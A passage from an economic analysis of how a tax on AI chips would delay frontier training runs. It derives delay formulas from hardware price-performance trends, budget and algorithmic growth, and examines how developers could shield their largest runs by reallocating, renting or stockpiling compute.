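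A heavy, lasting tax pushes ε towards 1, because developers need the extra money every year, and more of it as they grow. If revenue per unit of compute doesn't rise to match, they depend on investors who get no extra capacity for the extra spending. Once those investors refuse, the budget is fixed and ε is 1. A slowdown like Anthropic's in the third quarter would make investors refuse sooner. Anthropic would then have room to cut back, because in the data centres it leases itself, it secures the buildings early but waits to order chips until it is surer how many it needs.

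## Turning a higher price into months or years of delay

If compute costs 1.6 times as much, a developer with a fixed budget can still train the model it had planned, but it has to wait until chips have improved enough for the same money to buy as much compute as before. That takes about 14 months at the recent pace of improvement. But developers' budgets have been growing very quickly, which makes the delay much shorter. If record training runs keep growing at the rate they have since 2020, the same price rise delays them by about three and a half months.

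### How fast chips get cheaper

A common rule of thumb is that the price-performance of AI chips, the computing speed that a dollar buys, doubles every two years. It goes back to an early Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs, and every 2.07 years across the 26 that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning projects. Epoch AI thought two years was too optimistic, because researchers might have moved to better GPUs over time, and preferred a figure of about 2.5 years.

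That study gave every GPU model the same weight, however many units it sold. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI added up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, which doubles it every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Chips that sell in large numbers count for more, so the average mostly reflects Nvidia's products. Epoch AI also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits used to store each value, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement.

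*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025, again giving each model the same weight. Launch prices rose by 14.8 percent a year, but speed rose much faster, so at those prices a dollar bought 40.8 percent more 16-bit arithmetic each year, and 31.3 percent more of the slower but more precise 32-bit kind. The 16-bit figure rises to 49.7 percent with sparsity, a feature that lets recent chips skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero.

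| Estimate | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit with sparsity | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |

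The two recent studies agree more closely than the table suggests, because Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's 49 percent falls to 45 percent. Three years is a short period for estimating a trend, but a longer comparison supports the estimate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. Over nine years, that gain also comes to 49 percent a year.

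These figures all measure theoretical peak speed, but training runs also need to move data in and out of memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth a dollar buys grew by only about 8 percent a year. Training depends more on arithmetic than on memory, so 8 percent would be much too low a rate to use here, but the useful computing power a dollar buys has probably grown more slowly than peak speed per dollar.

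The other costs of compute depend largely on how much power the chips draw. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar, so for a given amount of compute, these costs have probably fallen at least as fast as chip costs. The calculations below use 49 percent a year for the whole cost of compute.

### Why progress comes in jumps

Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A chip's speed is fixed at release, so within a generation price-performance improves only when prices fall, and Nvidia has cut prices slowly. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The first large Blackwell product, the GB200, offered about 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did at its 2025 price,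 and the GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much. The actual path may be a little smoother, because Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips and so misses later discounts.

The length of the delay can therefore depend a good deal on when the tax begins. If a tax had raised the cost of compute to 1.6 times its old level at the start of 2023, Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that a developer with a fixed budget would have waited two years, until early 2025, to buy as much compute as before. If the same tax had begun in the second quarter of 2024, the wait would also have ended in early 2025, after about nine months. Assuming that compute per dollar grows at a constant 49 percent a year gives a delay of 14 months, which is best read as an average over many starting dates.

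The next jump in price-performance may be close. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has started to ship Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had not recorded any sales of it in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If Rubin improves price-performance as much as Blackwell did, a tax that began now would delay a developer with a fixed budget by less than the average.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose that without a tax, the compute of record training runs grows by the same factor every year, and let g be the natural logarithm of that factor. A tax that multiplies the price of compute by m multiplies the amount developers buy by m^(−ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. It therefore lowers the logarithm of their compute by ε × ln(m). Growth adds g to that logarithm every year, so the time needed to make up the loss, in years, is

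delay = ε × ln(m) / g

Suppose the largest training run to date uses 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of 2027, and this record grows fivefold a year, so g is 1.61. Without a tax, the first run of 10²⁸ FLOP comes about 17 months later, in early June 2028. With m at 1.6 and ε at 1, the tax leaves developers with 37.5 percent less compute at every date. This delays the run by 0.47/1.61, or 0.29 years (about 3.5 months), to late September 2028.

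The delay stays the same over time as long as the tax remains in place and growth continues at the same rate. A run due in 2028 and a run due in 2031 would each be three and a half months late. If the tax also slowed growth, the delay would be longer, but the formula doesn't include this effect.

The formula also assumes that the tax has been in force long enough to affect most of the chips in use. Existing chips are exempt, and developers probably respond less in the first year (an ε of around 0.5 instead of 1), so runs that begin soon after the tax takes effect would be delayed less.

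### When only hardware improves

If developers' budgets stay flat and their runs get no longer, training compute can grow only because hardware gets cheaper. The elasticity then makes no difference to the delay. Let h be the yearly fall in the logarithm of the price of compute, which is 0.40 when a dollar buys 49 percent more each year. Developers respond to falling prices with the same elasticity as to a tax, so their compute grows at a rate of g = εh. Putting this into the formula gives

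delay = ε × ln(m) / (ε × h) = ln(m) / h

A developer with a low ε loses little compute to the tax, but it also gains little each year from cheaper hardware. At ε = 0.5 and m = 1.6, it loses 21 percent of its compute, which then grows by 22 percent a year. At ε = 1, it loses 37.5 percent, and its compute grows by 49 percent a year. In both cases it takes about 14 months to regain the lost compute. The delay is the same because the tax raises the price of compute to its level about 14 months earlier, and developers buy what they would have bought at that price.

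If the price of compute doubles, the delay is the time hardware takes to double its price-performance. That is 1.7 years by Epoch AI's recent estimate and two years by the older rule of thumb. If the price rises by 60% (m = 1.6), the growth rates in the table of estimates give delays of 14 to 21 months.

### When budgets grow as well

Training compute has grown much faster than hardware has improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in hardware gives 5.2, so larger budgets and cheaper chips account for the whole increase.

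If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.2 months. With ε at 1, a tax that doubles the price of compute therefore delays a training run by 5.2 months, compared with 1.7 to 2 years when only hardware improves. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor, so the delay would be 6 months at fourfold growth and 4.6 months at sixfold growth.

The elasticity matters again in this case. If b is the part of growth that comes from larger budgets, then g = εh + b, and the delay is

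ε × ln(m) / (εh + b)

When b is zero, ε cancels, as before. When b is large, nearly all the growth would happen regardless of chip prices, so a developer with half the elasticity is delayed about half as long. If total growth is fivefold, halving ε exactly halves the delay.

Growth in the largest training runs may have slowed recently. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If records had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would now be about ten times that size. A run that large may well exist, because developers rarely publish their training compute. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also observes that AI systems improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. If the growth rate is now threefold a year, a rise to 1.6 times the old price would delay a run by 5.1 months instead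 of 3.5.

### Three tax rates compared

The table applies the formula to three tax rates, with the running example's chip share of 60 percent and full pass-through.

| Chip tax | m | Only hardware improves | Fivefold growth, ε = 1 | Fivefold growth, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.15 | 4 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 1.6 | 1.2 years | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 500% | 4 | 3.5 years | 10 months | 5 months |

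The delay rises with the logarithm of the price, so each equal increase in the tax adds less delay than the last. Raising the rate from 100 to 500 percent multiplies the tax by five but the delay by only three.

If sellers absorbed half of a 100 percent tax, m would be 1.3. The delay would fall from 14 months to eight in the hardware-only case, and from 3.5 months to two at fivefold growth.

A developer that designs its own chips would also wait less. For Google's TPUs, the earlier estimate of m under a 100 percent tax was about 1.37, which gives a delay of 2.3 months at fivefold growth. The overall delay depends on when the first developer finishes. If Google would have finished first without the tax, or at the same time as a rival using Nvidia chips, the tax would delay the first completed run by 2.3 months rather than 3.5.

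### The tax that buys a year

To delay a training run by a year at ε = 1, a tax has to multiply the price of compute by the factor m that training compute grows by in a year. If only hardware improves, m is 1.49. Chips are 60 percent of the cost, so the tax has to raise their price by 0.49/0.6, or 82 percent. If training compute grows fivefold a year, m is 5 and the tax has to be about 670 percent.

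The next table adds a case between the two, in which record training runs grow about 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter.

| Training compute grows as fast as | Factor a year | Tax for one year's delay, ε = 1 | Tax for one year's delay, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49 | 82% | 82% |
| Computing power of all chips sold | 2.5 | 250% | 875% |
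| Record training runs since 2020 | 5 | 670% | 4,000% |

The largest of these rates are unreliable as forecasts, because nobody has observed demand at anything like the prices they imply. At 670 percent, a chip that the maker sells for $100 would cost the buyer $770, and 80 cents of every dollar developers spent on compute would go to the government. Developers might give up on large models, which would make the delay much longer than a year, or find ways around the tax, which would make it shorter. But the figures show that a tax governments might plausibly adopt, such as 25 percent, would cause far less than a year's delay while training compute is growing fivefold.

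### Before and after budgets reach their limit

The row of the table that applies depends on whether developers can still raise their budgets. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes two phases. In the "ramp-up" phase, training runs grow because developers spend more and hardware improves. In the "ramped up" phase, the leading developer already spends the most it is willing to spend on a run, so further growth comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware. Gloor was writing about limits on the size of training runs, not taxes, but his phases closely match the two cases. A 100 percent tax delays training runs by 3.5 months during the ramp-up and by 14 months after it.

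Economic growth would still raise budgets a little in the later phase. If they grew by 3 percent a year, the delay would be 13 months instead of 14.

Developers are still ramping up their spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, about 1 percent of its current yearly rate.

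This cannot go on for many years, because the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's. If OpenAI's spending triples and hardware improves by 49 percent each year, its compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, while the world's grows about 2.5-fold. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so at those rates it would need all of it by about the middle of 2029. If all the best-resourced developers together started from 40 percent and grew as fast as OpenAI, they would need all of it by the middle of 2027.

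As frontier labs come closer to using all AI compute, growth in their compute has to slow towards growth in total production, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out. At 2.5-fold annual growth and ε = 1, a 100 percent tax delays training runs by about six months. Even that growth requires rising investment. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.49, so spending has to rise by about 68 percent a year. The industry's capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and at that rate it would reach about $4.7 trillion in three years.

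Training compute has also grown because runs have become longer, but their length has a limit too. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, found that runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year and would last a full year by around 2029. Few developers would want a run to last longer than that, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake them. In Epoch AI's data, training compute grew 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted the same length. At 3.2-fold growth, a 100 percent tax delays training runs by 4.8 months.

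A tax could therefore delay later runs much more than earlier ones, even if its rate never changed. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year until budgets reach their limit in January 2030, and after that grows only as hardware improves. With ε at 1, a 100 percent tax delays a run due in early 2029 by three and a half months. It delays a run due in January 2030 by 14 months, to March 2031, because only cheaper hardware can make up for the lost compute. Which delay matters to a government depends on whether the models that most worry it arrive during the fivefold growth or need a run as large as the one due in January 2030.

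### Better algorithms

In December 2022, commenters on *Updating my AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed a GPU tax. The post predicted that regulation would delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years. One commenter thought a GPU tax would have a straightforward effect on timelines, and another asked how high the tax would have to be to delay them by even a year. The reply was that nobody could say without knowing how fast algorithms were improving. Another comment estimated that a worldwide 100 percent surtax on AI chips would make a difference of "only months", because effective compute was doubling more than once a year.

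Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as extra operations, so its yearly growth factor is the product of the yearly growth factors for training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

The estimate in that comment agrees with the formula. If effective compute doubled every year and developers had fixed budgets, a tax that doubled the price of compute would delay training runs by one year. The delay would be shorter if effective compute grew faster or if the tax raised the price by less (an m of 1.6 instead of 2). One participant asked whether the claim was about the largest training runs or all the compute in the world. The answer affects the estimated delay, because the compute used in record runs has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown only 2.5-fold.

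One commenter in the same discussion thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that governments would cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99 percent. If compute grows tenfold a year, a cut of exactly 99 percent would delay training runs by two years. With ε at 1, a chip tax would have to raise the price of compute a hundredfold to reduce purchases by as much, which would require a rate of 16,500 percent.

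Estimates of the growth rate have gone up since then. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investments and 3 for better algorithms, and round the result down to a factor of 10 a year. They call this conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, or 10- to 30-fold combined. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for software alone, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. With fivefold growth in compute, that best guess implies 50-fold growth a year.

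If a tax had no effect on algorithms, these rates would make the delay very short. With ε at 1, a 100 percent tax would postpone a given level of effective compute by 2.4 months at tenfold growth and by 1.4 months at 50-fold growth. The same tax would still delay a run of a given size in FLOP by 3.5 months, but developers could reach the same ability sooner with a smaller run. Even at tenfold growth, delaying a given level of effective compute by a year would require a 1,500 percent tax.

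### How a tax would slow algorithms too

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a tax that leaves them with less of it should also slow algorithmic progress. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made this point, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned it into a model. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E the compute used for experiments, they assume that A improves at a speed proportional to

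A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast.

In this model, algorithms cancel out of the delay, just as ε did when only hardware improved. Suppose a 100 percent tax delays both training and experiments by three and a half months. The discoveries that depend on those experiments eventually fall equally far behind. When a developer has the compute for a given run, its algorithms are only as good as they would have been on the original date, so the run produces the same model as it would have without the tax, three and a half months later. The cancellation isn't immediate, because developers keep what they learned before the tax, but Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to adjust within months.

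Their model leaves out researchers' work, which a chip tax doesn't make more expensive. In an extension, they let algorithmic progress depend on both compute and labour. The following delays assume that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, which is their own estimate, and that compute grows fivefold. A 100 percent tax then delays a given level of effective compute by 2.0 months if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, 2.7 months if half of it comes from growing experiments, and 3.5 months if it depends only on compute.

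The delay also depends on how algorithms improve, because some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If efficiency kept rising with scale at that rate, a developer with 37.5 percent less compute would also get about 18 percent less benefit from its algorithms, so its effective compute would fall by nearly half. But a frontier run uses about ten billion times as much compute as those experiments, so the trend may not hold at that scale.

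Better data could offset part of the delay. The same post attributes most software progress to better training data rather than new algorithms. Developers buy some of this data from companies such as Surge AI, and a chip tax wouldn't change its price. They might buy more of it to make up for more expensive compute. But they also use existing models to generate data, which takes compute.

AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which should bring the delay closer to 3.5 months. Epoch AI reports that the value of the work coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. Unlike human researchers, these agents run on chips, so a tax that left a developer with 37.5 percent less compute would also leave it with fewer agents. But if AI systems improved their own software so quickly that they needed hardly any additional chips, developers could make up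 for missing chips with better software within weeks, and a chip tax would cause almost no delay. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility from their model.

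## How developers can protect their largest training runs from the tax

A developer with 37.5 percent less compute can shrink its largest training run by less than 37.5 percent. The estimate of a three-and-a-half-month delay assumes a proportional cut, because the delay formula treats the largest run as a constant share of the developer's total compute. A developer would probably cut everything else before it cut that run. It can give the run a larger share of its compute, rely on chips bought before the tax, rent chips from other owners, or train for longer. All of these options have drawbacks, and none works indefinitely.

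### Giving the run a larger share

Developers use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for things other than the final runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute to serve customers. Final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D figure, and most of that was probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of its ranges for chips, days and rental price implies a cost of about $400 million.

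Two Chinese developers have since published their accounts, and Denain and Wu (2026) used them in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to check whether OpenAI was unusual. They put final runs at 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, or 12.2 percent for MiniMax without its video models. Final runs make up a somewhat higher share of the actual computation because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

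The share of OpenAI's R&D compute used for its largest training run may have fallen after 2024, because GPT-5 didn't follow the company's pattern of using far more training compute for each generation. Epoch AI points out that this left more R&D compute relative to the size of the runs. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, about half of it on R&D. Another $400 million run would have used only about 5 percent of that R&D spending.

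Suppose a developer planned to use 100 units of R&D compute, 10 for its largest training run and 90 for experiments and other research, and the tax leaves it with 62.5. If it keeps the run at 10 units, the run's share rises to 16 percent and 52.5 units remain for research, 42 percent less than planned. Cutting everything equally would reduce research compute by 37.5 percent, so protecting the run leaves only 7 percent less for research than an equal cut would. If the run's planned share were 22.6 percent, as at MiniMax, the protected run would take 36 percent of the remaining compute and research compute would fall by 48 percent.

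Protecting a final training run is harder than these yearly shares suggest, because the run needs many chips at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 390,000 a year later. That suggests it had the equivalent of roughly 200,000 in the summer of 2024, when it probably used about 63,000, nearly a third, to train GPT-4.5. With 37.5 percent less compute, OpenAI would have needed half of its total for the same run. If customers had also kept their share, it would have had to stop about nine tenths of its other research until the run ended.

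A developer could instead take compute from customers, but that compute earns revenue. Customers accounted for about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. 许, in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's current gross margin on serving its models at 85 percent. If compute is the main cost, each dollar spent on compute for customers brings in up to $6.70, and would still bring in about $4 if the tax made compute 1.6 times as expensive.

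Before Anthropic rented more computing capacity in 2026, a shortage meant that even paying subscribers faced message caps, slower service at peak hours and time limits on its coding tool, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer might accept a few months of such limits to complete a record training run, but if customers left, it would have less money for the next one.

### Chips bought before the tax

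The exemption for installed chips helps a developer most in the first year. If its stock would have grown 2.2-fold that year without the tax, new chips would make up 55 percent of the year-end stock. Cutting purchases by 37.5 percent then reduces that stock by only 20 percent.

The 2.2 comes from Epoch AI, which compared OpenAI's yearly spending on compute in mid-2024 and mid-2025. But a dollar bought more computing power in the second year, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. At that growth rate, new chips make up 75 percent of the stock, so the exemption protects less of it. The table shows the shortfall for a developer that retires no chips and spends as much on new compute each year as it would have without the tax.

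| Growth of the stock without the tax | Shortfall after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold a year | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 22.5% | 31.5% | 35% |
| 4-fold a year | 28% | 35% | 37% |

At 2.5-fold growth, the exemption reduces the delay to a run due one year into the tax from 3.5 months to about two, if the run's share of compute stays the same. By the third year this advantage is almost gone because the old chips, though they still work, are a small part of total compute.

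The exemption belongs to whoever owns the chips, so developers that rent may not benefit from it. Once new compute costs 1.6 times as much, owners of old chips can raise their prices when their contracts allow. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX describes renting compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could ask for a higher rent within three months of a tax.

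Developers would also keep old chips for longer, which uses more electricity. In the earlier breakdown of data-centre costs, electricity was about 5 percent of the yearly cost of compute. A chip that needed three times as much power for the same work would raise that to about 16 percent of the old total, much less than the cost of replacing the chip. Where power is scarce, however, the old chip also uses grid capacity that could support three times as much computing on new chips.

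### Buying before the tax begins

If a government announces a tax well before it takes effect, developers can add to their exempt stock by buying chips early. American importers similarly rushed goods into the country in early 2025, ahead of that year's tariffs.

Even without counting interest, a developer that buys chips early gets less computing speed per dollar, because the speed a dollar buys grows by about 49 percent a year. If the chips would sit unused until the developer needed them, a 100 percent tax passed on fully to buyers makes it worth buying up to 21 months ahead, and a 25 percent tax about seven months ahead.

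The 2025 rush is only a loose guide to what would happen with AI chips, because Nvidia's customers already want more than it can deliver. A rush of orders would mostly lengthen the queue or raise the price, so the leading developers could stockpile only by taking chips that others would have bought. They would also need data centres to house the chips. A new one typically takes one to two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, although xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

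Buying chips before the tax starts probably adds little protection. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, planned to buy another 150 in the first year of the tax, and manages to buy 15 of them beforehand at the old price. The rest of its budget then buys 84 units, compared with 135 without the tax. Its year-end shortfall is 20 percent, compared with 22.5 percent if it had bought nothing early. The advantage fades within two or three years as the developer's stock of compute grows, and a government could prevent any advantage by taxing all purchases from the day it announces the tax.

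### Renting from other owners

The leading developers don't use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and xAI add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide, which gives the five developers 38 percent. That total assumes new chips take one quarter to install. If they take two, the total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

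A record training run needs only a small share of the compute held outside the five developers. A tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025, concentrated into four months, comes to about 260,000 H100 equivalents. Replacing 37.5 percent of that would take about 100,000 H100 equivalents, or 1 percent of that outside compute.

A developer can rent chips on this scale, even from a rival. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Forlini puts Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. But rented chips aren't always suitable for training. Colossus 1 mixes several kinds of chip, which made it inefficient for training xAI's own models, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses it to serve customers. Using rented chips this way can still help a training run by freeing better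 chips elsewhere. A run can also use chips in more than one place. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were each trained across several clusters.

Google and Meta can move their own chips to a training run instead of renting more, because they use much of their compute to serve cloud customers or to choose what people see in their feeds. They would lose rental or advertising revenue by doing so.

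Renting protects a run only if the developer pays more than the current users would. A developer with a fixed budget can outbid them for one run by spending less on something else, but it cannot do so for all its compute, because rents rise along with the price of new chips. Other users bear part of the cost through higher rents. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

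Protecting all of the five developers' work would be far harder than protecting only their largest training runs. If the tax eventually reduced the world's compute from 16 million H100 equivalents to 10 million and the five kept all of theirs, their share would rise from 38 to 61 percent, and everyone else would lose 61 percent of their compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold. At those rates, the five would need all the world's compute after 1.7 years with the tax, compared with 3.3 years without it.

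### Training for longer

With 37.5 percent fewer chips, a developer can complete a run of the planned size by training 1.6 times as long. A 100-day run then takes 160 days and, if it starts on the planned date, finishes two months late. That is better than waiting three and a half months for more compute. But stretching a six-month run adds 3.6 months, so the developer might as well wait.

Developers have probably used up most of their room to make record runs longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and record runs will reach that limit around 2027 if they keep getting longer at the recent rate. If GPT-4.5 took four months in 2024 and record runs have lengthened at that rate since, they now take eight or nine months.

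The best length depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Suppose a developer fixes both when the run starts, and what it could start with improves at a logarithmic rate of g a year. If the run must end on a given date and lasts L years, the effective compute it can use is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the continuous annual rate of improvement. A best length of nine months corresponds to 3.8-fold improvement a year, and the six months in Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario corresponds to 7.4-fold. A tax that reduces compute by the same percentage at every date leaves g unchanged, so it does not change the best length. A developer whose runs are already that long gains nothing by extending them.

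### Saving compute through better methods

The economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Developers might likewise respond to a chip tax by finding training methods that need less compute. These methods would let a smaller run produce an equally good model, but they would not make a run of a given size in FLOP happen sooner.

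Developers have room to save compute. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training uses only 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed. A developer that raised this from 25 to 40 percent would offset the whole tax in the running example. A developer can also improve on its best model without a larger run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

But only savings that the tax itself causes can offset it, and developers look for savings anyway. Without a chip tax, the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's measure, while the computing power behind it grew only 2.6-fold. A developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute already has a strong reason to waste less of it, so its engineers may not find many more ideas just because the price rises.

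The nearest thing to a test comes from Chinese developers, who have had to manage with much less compute. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025, while OpenAI spent 23 times as much in 2024. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 23-fold gap equals nearly two years of growth. Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cyber abilities that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier.

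This is some evidence for induced savings, but it covers only one area of ability, and Z.ai's compute has probably grown since 2025. Developers that are behind can also copy those ahead. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude, and MiniMax could use these as training data. A tax on every developer would also fall on the leader, which has nobody to copy. Even for followers, Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because a follower must still do a new training run after it learns what works.

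A 1.6-fold price rise is much smaller than a tenfold gap, so developers could plausibly offset some of the rise, perhaps mostly by making better use of existing chips. But new algorithms come from experiments, so a developer that cuts experiments to protect its largest run will probably find fewer new algorithms.

### When the protection runs out

Even without a tax, developers may need to give their largest runs a growing share of their compute. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that this could let them keep expanding those runs fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. With a tax, they would sooner run out of compute to shift from other uses.

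Suppose that without the tax, R&D compute would grow 2.5-fold a year and the compute used in record runs would grow fivefold, so a record run's share of R&D compute would double every year. That share is 10 percent when the tax begins. The tax reduces chip purchases by 37.5 percent, and existing chips are exempt. After a year, the record run still happens on time, but it uses 26 percent of R&D compute instead of 20, which leaves 28 percent less compute for other research than there would be without the tax.

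This continues until the run takes as much R&D compute as the developer can spare. Nobody knows how much that is. MiniMax's 22.6 percent is the highest of the three known figures, and a developer at the frontier needs more experiments than one that can learn from others. The table shows results for three possible limits. Once a run reaches the limit, its size can grow only as fast as total R&D compute.

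| Largest share a run can take | Limit reached without the tax | Limit reached with the tax | Delay to the run that would have reached the limit without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 months | 9 months | 4.0 months |
| 30% | 19 months | 14 months | 5.0 months |
| 50% | 28 months | 22 months | 5.6 months |

With a limit of 30 percent, the tax causes no delay for the first 14 months. A run due at 19 months is five months late, and the delay for later runs approaches the six months the delay formula gives for 2.5-fold growth. With a limit of 50 percent, developers can protect their runs for almost two years, but by then they have little more than half the compute for other research that they would have had without the tax.

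If record runs now take only 5 percent of R&D compute, as the 2025 figures for OpenAI suggest they might, developers reach each limit ten months to a year later. The protection also lasts longer if a developer's own compute grows faster. If it grows fourfold a year, a run that starts at 10 percent doesn't reach the 30 percent limit for nearly three years with the tax, or five without it. But the world's compute is growing more slowly than that, so the developer would have to keep taking chips from other users, and the leading developers together could run out of chips to take within the three years.

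## When a tax slows the growth of compute and not only its level

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a constant 100 percent chip tax delays every training run by the same three and a half months. If something slowed the growth, the delay would get longer every year. For example, if growth fell from fivefold to fourfold a year, a run due after one year would be two months late, one due after three years would be six months late, and one due after six years would be almost a year late.

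Let g be the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and let g′ be its value after growth has slowed. A run due after T years is then late by

T × (g/g′ − 1)

A government could slow the growth of compute by raising the tax every year. Even a constant tax could slow it if buying fewer chips this year led to smaller budgets, worse chips or weaker algorithms next year.

### A tax that keeps rising

The computing speed that a dollar buys grows by about 49 percent a year. To cancel that growth, a tax has to raise the price multiplier, m, at the same rate, from 1 when the tax begins to 1.49 after one year, 2.22 after two and 3.31 after three. If chips make up 60 percent of the cost of compute and sellers pass the full tax on to buyers, the tax rate has to be 82 percent after one year, 203 percent after two and 385 percent after three.

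A developer with a flat budget could then buy no more compute each year than the year before. If ε is 1, training compute that would otherwise have grown fivefold a year would still grow 3.4-fold a year, and a run due after three years would finish a year late. By then the tax would have reached about 650 percent, close to the 670 percent at which a constant tax delays a run by a year. The delay depends on how high m is when the run takes place, so raising the tax gradually would delay the run no more than starting at the final rate, though the early increases would be easier to bear.

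At ε = 1, m would have to grow fivefold every year to stop all growth in training compute. The tax would have to reach 670 percent after one year, 4,000 percent after two and about 20,700 percent after three. At ε = 0.5, m would have to grow 25-fold every year.

Such a schedule would be hard to set in advance. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent for the yearly gain in performance per dollar, so the tax rate needed after three years could be from about 250 to 600 percent. Because the gains come in jumps, a smoothly rising tax would also overshoot between chip generations and fall behind when a new one arrived.

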